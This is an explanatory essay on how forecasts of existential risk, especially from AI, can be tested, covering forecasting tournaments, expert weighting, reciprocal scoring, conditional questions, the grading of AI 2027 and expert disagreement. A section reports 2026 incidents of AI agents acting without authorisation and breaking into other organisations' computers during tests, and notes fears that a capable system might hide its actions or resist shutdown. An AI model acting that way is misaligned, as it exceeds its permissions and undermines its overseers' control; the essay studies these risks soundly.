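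Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both climate technology and AI. People who work on a technology may well tend to believe in it, and in 2022 this optimism happened to make specialists' forecasts more accurate on AI, where progress turned out to be fast.

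The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose estimates of extinction to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk were all close to zero. Karger had half expected this. When he compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, the two groups had given similar answers to most of the short-range questions, so the outcomes of those questions could do little to show which group was right about 2100.

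More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. If he does, it will count against the superforecasters' forecast, but it won't show that AGI is deadly.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

One objection to the tournament was that people had been too busy with other subjects to argue properly about AI. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They chose eleven sceptics, who thought the danger from AI was very small, and eleven specialists who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The specialists had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. For eight weeks the participants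 read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried specialist spent 31.

Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worriers lowered their estimates, but three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything a sceptic had told them.

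Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two groups had not understood each other. This looks unlikely, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The second was that they expected different things to happen in the next few years. Participants tested this by looking for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' own estimates implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average, or 1.2 points out of 22.7.

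The sceptics thought such a finding had about a 1% chance. According to Karger, it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, a large change for them, but they would still be far below the worriers. Arithmetic also limits how far they could move. If a person's beliefs are consistent, her present estimate is the average of what she would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. A finding with a 1% chance that raised her estimate to p would contribute 0.01 × p to her present estimate. If that estimate is 0.1%, p can't exceed 10%. A sceptic who would move to 20% should therefore either think the finding less likely or already be more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly say that if one question could settle the matter, people would already disagree less.

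The third explanation, that the groups had different expectations of the distant future, fitted better. Both expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the worriers 88%. But when asked by what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worrier said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worriers 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very unhappy.

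This agreement is surprising, but it is weaker than it looks. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their 0.12% estimate for existential catastrophe. They must expect most of the danger to come later, or to take forms that people could survive. Neither group has shown any skill at forecasting that far ahead.

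Rosenberg and colleagues also found support for the fourth explanation, a difference in outlook that goes beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, but said they would respond to a demonstration of dangerous behaviour. The worriers started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Both outlooks draw on real history, and no fact about a particular AI model can establish which history is the better guide.

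The sceptics still took the risk seriously. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for governments to treat a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die differently from a 25% chance.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the lack of movement in forecasts during the tournament would be puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners who carefully weighed all the evidence. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will soon show whether they were right. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how high other people's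 long-range forecasts of AI risk were.

Whether the gap between the two groups' medians grows with time depends on whether one measures it as a difference or a ratio. For extinction by AI, the specialists' median was 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100, while the superforecasters' was 0.0001% and 0.38%. The difference grows from about 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points, which fits the explanation. But the specialists' estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and only about eight times for 2100, so by ratio the groups disagreed more on the forecasts that can be checked sooner.

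Honest forecasters could also agree about the near future but disagree about the distant future. Suppose one person expects the effects of AI to grow by 3% a year and another expects 10%. Their forecasts for two years out differ by 14%, but their forecasts for 78 years out differ by a factor of about 170. Neither has to be ignoring evidence, and they would see little in the first two years to change their minds.

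The second observation also has an innocent explanation. Many of the specialists came from a movement in which fear of AI is common, and people whose friends and colleagues mostly fear AI will expect other informed people to fear it too. This makes them poor judges of what superforecasters think, but not necessarily of AI. Both observations concern only the worried participants, but the superforecasters hardly changed their views either. A superforecaster who has done well by expecting little to change has as much reason as a worried participant to look for confirmation, and is just as unlikely to be embarrassed before 2100.

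Inattention and a clumsy format probably explain part of what happened in the tournament. They explain much less in the smaller project, where people had weeks to discuss one subject, partly by video call. Different starting assumptions seem to explain more. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners can't continue to disagree if they start with the same assumptions and know each other's estimates (and know that they know them). The proof doesn't cover people who start with different assumptions, as the sceptics and worriers plainly did.

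People may still hold on to those assumptions because they seek confirmation. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. Participants may have thought that their peers would do so only for a good reason, or they may not have wanted to be left alone with an unpopular view, and an observer couldn't tell these motives apart.

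### Asking again every month

The institute now asks similar questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and the public about what AI will be able to do and how it will affect society. Repeated surveys can show whether people's views change as AI develops, which a single tournament could not.

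The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's eighth round covered AI's overall effect on society, when AGI will arrive and how fast AI will progress on one of METR's tests. That round was the first to repeat a question from the panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025.

The panel's answers are harder to compare with those of 2022 because the panel draws on different kinds of specialist. A panel that includes economists will probably contain fewer people who joined their field because they feared AI. Any gap between specialists and superforecasters may therefore depend as much on whom the organisers invite as on what specialists know.

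The fourth round was about using AI to develop better AI. Some experts believe this will lead to an explosion in what AI can do, and the institute designed the questions around that possibility, as it explains in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. McCluskey had wanted the 2022 participants to focus on something very similar.

In another round, the panel asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. The institute published a summary in February 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report differed greatly from the summary and that "bullish" was the wrong word for superforecasters' views. Superforecasters have less at stake than most people in forecasts about extinction, but their livelihood depends on the answer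 to this question.

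## How can a judgement be tested before the event?

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to use the result, and the 2022 tournament found no link between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about long-range risk. Researchers have therefore tried tests that give results sooner. They score specialists on questions with known answers, pay forecasters to predict one another's forecasts, watch for early signs of danger and grade published scenarios. These tests can all expose bad judgement, but none directly checks a probability of extinction.

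### Questions with known answers

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists and combining them. In 1991 the risk analyst Roger Cooke published a version, now called the classical model, that gives more weight to specialists who have just shown that they know how uncertain they are. Calleo (2026) sets out the steps in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

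Suppose an analyst wants to know how much ash a volcano will throw out. She first asks specialists some "seed questions" from their field, whose answers she knows and they don't. For each question, a specialist gives three numbers, which he thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four bins. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated specialist should find about one true value in the lowest bin, nine in each of the two middle bins and one in the highest.

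| | Lowest bin | Lower middle | Upper middle | Highest bin | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | | |
| Cautious specialist | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 | 1.15 | 99.8% |
| Confident specialist | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.0009 | 1.76 | 0.2% |

The analyst calculates the calibration score as 2 × Σ n ln(n/m), where n is the number of true values in each bin and m is the number expected. The score is 1.8 for the cautious specialist and 16.4 for the confident one. Under the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly as the cautious specialist by luck 62% of the time, and at least as badly as the confident one about 0.09% of the time.

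The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It is Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability assigned to a bin and r is the share of the whole range that the bin covers. If the possible values on every question run from 0 to 100, the cautious specialist's lowest and highest numbers are always 20 apart (40, 50 and 60, for example), and the confident specialist's are 10 apart. Each specialist's weight is his calibration score multiplied by his information score. The confident specialist's information score is 1.5 times the cautious specialist's, but he is wrong so often that his calibration score is only about 1/700 as high, so he has almost no influence on the estimate of the ash. The analyst may also drop anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

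Overconfidence like his is common. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the model between 2006 and 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting the experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally. Cooke adds in the magazine Resources that good forecasting is not correlated with citations or status, which is a problem for anyone who picks specialists by reputation.

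In an early experiment, teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than their students on technical questions, so the scores do seem to reflect knowledge. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), which describes this experiment, objects to some studies that compared ways of weighting experts, because they judged the results by Cooke's own combined score on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Weights set this way will tend to score well on those questions even if they would do worse on new ones.

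Later studies partly answer this. In 2014 Eggstaff and colleagues set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, from *Resources*, reports the results for 62 studies and concludes that performance weighting is worthwhile. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* compared several measures of accuracy and found that performance weighting did better on all but one.

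Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, separate the benefit of weighting experts by performance from the benefit of asking them for ranges. They used data from 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and their baseline combined the experts' best guesses with equal weights. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights, then taking the median of the result, improved predictions by 46% over that baseline. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how unsure they were, which any organiser can do without knowing who is best.

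Calleo points out that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are independent, when errors on them often have a common cause. An economist who forecast in 2019 how much twenty countries would grow in 2020 would have been too high on nearly all of them because of the pandemic, and the score would count each miss as a separate error. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies from the social sciences, he estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 on his measure, even a thousand questions carry no more information than about 15 independent ones.

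This matters for AI because one improvement in language models can determine the answers to many questions at once, as it did in the 2022 tournament. Seed questions about AI may also be the wrong kind. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) distinguishes "domain" questions, which come from the same field as the question of interest and may measure the same thing, from "adjacent" questions, which are less closely related. Every seed question for extinction is adjacent at best. The model is much better suited to parts of the nuclear winter calculation, such as how much soot a burning city produces, because an analyst can ask about fires that have been measured.

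### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring can score forecasts before the answers are known, and the organisers of the 2022 tournament used it for questions about 2100. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other group's median. If she expects the others to look for the truth, she does best by looking for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the natural one for such teams to converge on.

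To test this, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered $100 prizes to the most accurate forecasters in one group, to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters in another, and to winners drawn at random in a control group. The table shows each group's typical error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

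| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error of whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prize | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters made best guesses as accurate as those of people who tried to match reality. Their full probability distributions were slightly less accurate, and the difference was statistically significant. Both groups did clearly better than people whose prize was awarded at random.

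The experiment had an advantage that a forecast of extinction would lack, because the superforecasters on the panel could win money for being right about 30 June. Anyone predicting the panel's forecasts was therefore indirectly predicting the actual outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) says that this makes the set-up much closer to a related method, proxy scoring, than to reciprocal scoring. If the panel had only been predicting another panel's forecasts, nothing would have tied either panel's forecasts to the oil price.

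Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with one another can go wrong, as Karger and colleagues discuss. Suppose three people must say how many will die in pandemics over the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. Answering zero takes no effort, reaching 100 million takes a quick search, and reaching 500 million takes serious modelling. If everyone says zero, nobody can gain by changing her answer, and the same is true of the other two figures. The remedy is to include at least one person who will certainly do the modelling, and to make sure the others know it. They then have to do the modelling too if they want to match her answer.

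That deals with laziness but not with honest errors that everyone shares. In the mathematical model behind the method, each forecaster receives a signal that is correct on average, and signals get more precise with effort. But suppose every signal is too high by the same amount, b, perhaps because all the forecasters read the same books. Then each forecaster's forecast and the average she is paid to match both rise by b. The distance between them stays the same, so she earns as much as she would have without the error. More effort would make her signal more precise, but it would not remove b.

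A forecaster who is right for reasons that the others would reject has an incentive to hide her view. Karger and colleagues consider a forecaster who has read an obscure article. They calculate that if each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But all 50 may have already heard an argument, such as that AI could kill everyone or that this fear is silly, and dismissed it. A forecaster who still finds the argument convincing earns more by leaving it out of her answer.

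In a more realistic trial in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many American Covid-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. Nobody can ever observe the answers, because that would require seeing the United States over the same period both with and without each policy. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives.

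A later study of European regions supported the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings did relatively little. But the forecasters had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence for it. Those studies usually examined looser orders than the one in the tournament.

Forecasters also predicted total deaths if policy did not change, and these predictions can be checked against the record. The median forecast was 280,000 American deaths in 2020, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but 317,000 had died by the end of September. Two careful teams who could not talk to each other had agreed closely on the policies, yet their combined forecast of deaths was far too low. Agreement between independent groups is therefore some evidence that they took the task seriously, but only weak evidence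 that they were right. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that any gains from the method may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

### Signs that would change the estimate

A conditional forecast connects a distant event with a nearer one. Take someone who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 5%. She names a sign that could appear by 2030 and gives it a 30% chance. If it appears she will raise her estimate to 12%, and if it doesn't she will lower it to 2%. These numbers are consistent, because their weighted average is her present estimate:

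0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2% = 3.6% + 1.4% = 5%.

If the sign has appeared by 2030, she scores better than a rival who gave it a 1% chance, and with enough signs of this sort people could measure her calibration. But nothing that happens in 2030 tests her 12% estimate of catastrophe. Suppose a second forecaster also gave the sign a 30% chance but thinks it is unrelated to catastrophe, so his estimate stays at 5% whether or not it appears. If it does appear, the two get identical scores, and its appearance gives us no reason to prefer her 12% to his 5%. To compare those estimates, we would need many worlds in which the sign had appeared, and we would have to wait until 2100 in each of them.

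In 2030, we can also check whether she really moves to 12%. If she finds reasons to stay at 5%, she either misjudged how she would respond or wasn't willing to change her estimate, which is worth knowing about a supposed expert.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters to find signs that would change people's minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. They scored each question by how much someone could expect to learn from its answer, as a percentage of the most they could learn from any answer. If that maximum means settling the matter completely, the sign in the example above would score about 10%. With the superforecasters, the best of the 75 questions scored 6.3%. It was whether AI will have unintentionally killed more than a million people by 2050, with no effective response. The best of the popular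 questions they took from forecasting websites scored only 0.28%. One of these was whether a machine would pass for human in conversation, and the answer would hardly have changed a superforecaster's view of extinction.

Eight sceptical superforecasters and eleven worried specialists said how much various signs would change their estimates of the chance of extinction by AI. The superforecasters' average estimate was 0.25%, and the specialists' was 16.8%. Only four to six specialists answered each question.

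| Sign | Superforecasters would multiply their estimate by | Specialists would multiply theirs by |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, a vote, the internet or free movement | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2030, experts or developers conclude after a costly incident that a top laboratory's AI behaved deceptively | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2.4 | 1.4 |

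The specialists would move less partly because they already expect such things, and partly because an estimate of 17% can't be multiplied by 13 without exceeding 100%. Even so, seeing a sign may not bring the groups together. If the last sign appeared, the superforecasters would raise their estimate from 0.25% to about 0.6%, and the specialists would raise theirs from 17% to about 24%. The difference in percentage points would grow, although the ratio between the estimates would shrink.

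People also disagree about whether a given sign should raise or lower estimates of the danger. A reader suggested that a frightening incident might reduce the danger by alerting governments to it. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that worried participants in its earlier project had said the same about incidents that killed many people, and would have lowered their estimates after one. In the newer study, a similar group would have raised theirs after an AI system deprived people of money or votes. Perhaps they expected a weaker public reaction to that, but with so few participants the difference may be due to chance.

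Anyone can now forecast some of these questions on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public page that closes on 1 July 2100.

### AI agents that exceeded their limits

A precursor event is a smaller or partial event that a theory of catastrophe predicts will come before the catastrophe itself. In 2026 leading AI companies disclosed several incidents that look like precursors. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) did things their developers had not authorised, and some broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The companies contained the agents and paused some of their work.

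Incidents of this kind support a theory most strongly if someone predicted them in writing beforehand. The old idea of instrumental convergence predicts that AI systems will resist being switched off, but it gives no date or threshold, so nobody can score it. The questions in *Conditional Trees* are more exact, and they came from interviews that ended in 2023. One is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has done something like infiltrating key systems or hacking. The 2026 incidents come close to this description, but whether they fit depends on what they cost and whether halting an agent or a training run counts as disabling the system.

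*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027, beyond the hype already present in 2025. Its author published this so that people could hold him to it. Break-ins by unsupervised software seem to count against this prediction, but he didn't say who decides what is scary, and he may reply that nobody was hurt.

The incidents confirm that current agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for, and that laboratories' precautions sometimes fail to stop them. Someone who believed that AI is only a tool that does what people tell it to should change their mind, but someone who already expected faulty software to do damage has less reason to. Suppose the theory that advanced AI will escape human control made such incidents 90% likely by now, and the theory that AI is merely unreliable made them 60% likely. The incidents then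 favour the first theory by 1.5 to 1, so a reader who had given it a 20% chance, and the second 80%, should now give the first 27%.

These incidents leave open most of the questions about whether a break-in could lead to a catastrophe. An agent that broke into a computer to do better in a test was caught, and it may have had no aim that lasted beyond the test. A more capable system might hide what it was doing, as many safety researchers fear, or its developers might by then have learned from the earlier failures. As with the nuclear near misses, people can cite the same incidents as proof of danger or, because they were contained, as proof of control. Counting further incidents helped to settle the argument about reactors, but it may not do so for AI because companies replace their systems within months.

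### Grading a scenario

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to combine scenarios with forecasting. Planners would imagine several futures, then write clusters of questions whose early answers indicate which future is developing. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, takes a similar approach but with a single future. It describes month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027, and it includes numbers that anyone can check.

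Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its *AI 2027* predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on the quantitative measures, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on course.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by the middle of the year | 74.5%, up from 72% when the scenario appeared |
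| The leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | It reached that value by October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

A scenario this detailed was very unlikely to come true exactly. If it made 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, there would be about a 1% chance that all of them were right. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says in *50* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP, that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis is useful even if it is unlikely. Grading the scenario's pace is therefore sensible, because it measures how far off the scenario was instead of only declaring it false.

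But the 65% depends on several choices. The graders, who had also written the predictions, averaged over categories of prediction. Using the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the graders thought that this gave the subject too much weight. Their reason is good, and they published the alternative in a footnote. On the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, progress was at 66% of the pace in the graph they had originally shared, but that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace their model implied. A low mark for AI's contribution to research came mostly from a change in what they believed about early 2025, as one of them explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts. They had trouble marking their own predictions and an obvious interest in the result, but the grading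 is more useful than most because they were open about these problems.

They then used the pace to correct the forecast. The scenario has AI fully taking over programming at the start of 2027, 21 months after it was published. At 65% of the pace, 21 months becomes 32, which moves that step to late 2027, and superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power, they put the whole process between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This assumes the later part of the scenario is right about everything except speed. The grades for 2025 can't support that assumption, because people were still doing most of the research that year, and the scenario becomes dangerous only when AI systems take over the research.

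They also do not cover control. One commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* wrote, "We can't grade 'the model was aligned' until something goes properly wrong." The article does record one possible miss. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more unprompted outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but during 2025 a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting.

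Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, already had some standing because of a 2021 blog post predicting the five years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, except that American limits on chip exports and AI's victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy came earlier than he had predicted, and AI propaganda did not grow as he expected. The record is impressive, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers remember the one whose predictions turned out well. A list that includes the failures gives a fairer picture. One programmer offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own project would have human-level AI by the end of 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false. It marks as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then.

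Predicting AI test scores accurately may not bear on the larger dispute over timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores. But it points out that someone can expect human-level AI to arrive late because she thinks tests are a poor guide to it, rather than because she expects low scores. She could predict every score correctly and still disagree with Lifland about when human-level AI will arrive.

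### Covid-19 as a trial run

The people who had to forecast the Covid-19 pandemic had almost no precedent for it, and the outcome was known within months. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to make four numerical predictions for the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). The median expert predicted 30,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and the median layperson 25,000. The official figure was 75,346, according to CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's*.

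For each answer, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth. If they were well calibrated, three of their four ranges would have contained it on average. The experts averaged 1.8, and the public did worse. The experts remained more accurate even compared with only the laypeople who were best with numbers, so skill with numbers doesn't fully explain their advantage.

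Specialist knowledge therefore helped with a new disease. The experts understood how infections spread and could reason from records of influenza and SARS. Knowledge helped much less in forecasting how people would behave. UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* describes research in which social scientists' forecasts of the pandemic's effects on society were not much better than laypeople's. Shanteau's distinction between judging things and judging behaviour would predict this pattern.

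Researchers chose to study Covid-19 because it turned out badly. They don't run surveys on how far experts overestimated the deaths from an outbreak that fizzled out, so the Covid-19 result doesn't show that people underestimate unprecedented disasters, or that the true risk of extinction must be higher than they say. The participants also had a great advantage over anyone forecasting extinction, because the pandemic had already started by April 2020 and they only had to judge its size.

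### Betting on the end of the world

People sometimes say that those who really believe in a coming catastrophe should bet on it. The pessimist has to be paid first, because nobody can collect after everyone is dead. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will kill everyone. If AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

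But this is also a loan. Doubling $100 in 13 years means paying about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who could borrow $100 elsewhere at 2% would owe $129 after 13 years, so Caplan's terms are attractive to him only if he thinks the chance of having to pay the $200 is below 65%, which means a risk of at least 35%. A person who normally borrows at 5.5% or more could accept the same terms without fearing AI. The method also doesn't work for small risks. At an interest rate of 2%, a 1% chance that the world will end adds only $1.31 to the fair repayment, much less than ordinary doubts about whether the borrower will pay would add.

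So the bet shows at most that Yudkowsky means what he says, which few people doubted. If the world still exists in 2030, that will favour an estimate of zero risk over an estimate of 35%, but only by about 1.5 to 1.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts too, and could take some of these tests more easily than people can. It takes about 1,100 questions on rare events to tell an exact forecaster from one who never gives a probability below 1%. No superforecaster would want to answer that many, but an AI system could do so in an afternoon. If the questions were about the coming month, researchers would soon have a long record of its forecasts on very unlikely events, which no human forecaster has.

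AI forecasters are currently tested mostly on questions whose answers are uncertain. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes the instructions for an AI system that screens questions for such tests. Under these instructions, a good question needs research, and its answer should not be almost certainly true or false. People should also expect new information to emerge before the question is settled, as with a close election. These criteria are reasonable for ranking forecasters quickly, but they exclude the questions that would show how a system handles a one-in-a-thousand risk.

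A good record of forecasting rare events might not carry over to extinction, whether the forecaster is a person or an AI system. An AI model can learn from written accounts how often floods, coups and bank failures follow certain signs, but it can learn about extinction only from what people have said about it. Its estimate of the risk from AI also depends on how its developer trained it to talk about its own dangers. An outsider would need to know what the developer rewarded in training before treating that estimate as a forecast.

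## How do the public and governments decide whom to believe?

Voters and ministers can't run these tests themselves, and they have to act before most of the results arrive. In practice they defer, adopting a belief because someone they judge more competent holds it. They also have to choose whom to defer to when experts disagree. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

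Goldman separates a field's primary questions, which its researchers are trying to answer, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. An expert in the full sense has many true beliefs about both and can use them to answer new questions. Someone who can answer only the secondary questions is an expert in a weaker sense. Many people are experts on extinction by AI in this weaker sense, because they know the arguments and who holds them, but nobody can show that they have correctly answered the primary question of how likely extinction by AI is.

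### Three prizewinners who disagree

Credentials give little help in deciding whom to believe in the best-known disagreement about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for research on neural networks that underlies modern AI. According to an essay in UnHerd, Hinton regularly warns that AI could kill everyone and Bengio calls human extinction the worst-case scenario, while LeCun calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, because those who award it confirm that the holder has mastered methods and facts they accept. The Turing judges confirmed that all three men understand neural networks, which helps a journalist tell them from charlatans but not decide which of them is right about extinction.

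The essay compares this choice with one an educated reader faced in 1933. The chemist Frederick Soddy had long argued that atoms could release enormous energy, but Ernest Rutherford, his former collaborator, said that anyone who expected power from splitting them was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterward. The essay concludes that a layperson should be uncertain when eminent experts disagree, and that uncertainty about the end of the world is a good reason to be scared.

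This is sensible advice, but the essay's example is a case where the more alarming view turned out to be right. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere also came from an eminent physicist, and it was groundless. Goldman's signs would probably have misled a reader in 1933, since Rutherford was the greater authority on the nucleus and other physicists shared his doubts. He was right that his own method used more energy than it released, but wrong to rule out a method that nobody had thought of yet.

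A layperson can also listen to the arguments, although most of the steps are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot know whether they are true. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns her not to rely on speed and polish, which debaters and coached witnesses can learn. In June 2023 an audience in Toronto watched Bengio and Max Tegmark argue that AI research poses an existential threat, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Neither side was clearly superior enough to change large numbers of minds. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards.

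*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says there are two ways to choose between experts: assessing the issue oneself or assessing the experts. It describes the first as extremely unpromising, because training gives experts a significant advantage. On extinction by AI, experts have this advantage for only part of the issue. A layperson can't judge whether a training method will make a model deceptive, but a retired civil servant may judge as well as any computer scientist whether governments would cooperate after a disaster.

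### Interests and records

Experts' interests are often easier to discover than their competence. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Readers should therefore give less weight to a company's praise for its own drug and more to its criticism of it. By the same reasoning, Hinton's warnings about AI deserve somewhat more weight because he left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers.

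But all three prizewinners have interests. LeCun worked for Meta, which had reasons to oppose restrictions, and then left to start a company developing an alternative to language models. Bengio runs a non-profit that seeks money from people who take the danger seriously. Hinton is now known outside science largely for his warnings. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a layperson should do when every expert may be biased or have interests that differ from hers, and suggests this may be the usual situation. A court would have faced this problem in the collider lawsuits. This sign is probably most useful when people speak against their own interests.

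Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only a specialist can check this today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day. After enough successes, people can recognise an expert without understanding her methods. Forecasters of extinction can't build up such a record, because nobody would be left to see a correct forecast come true.

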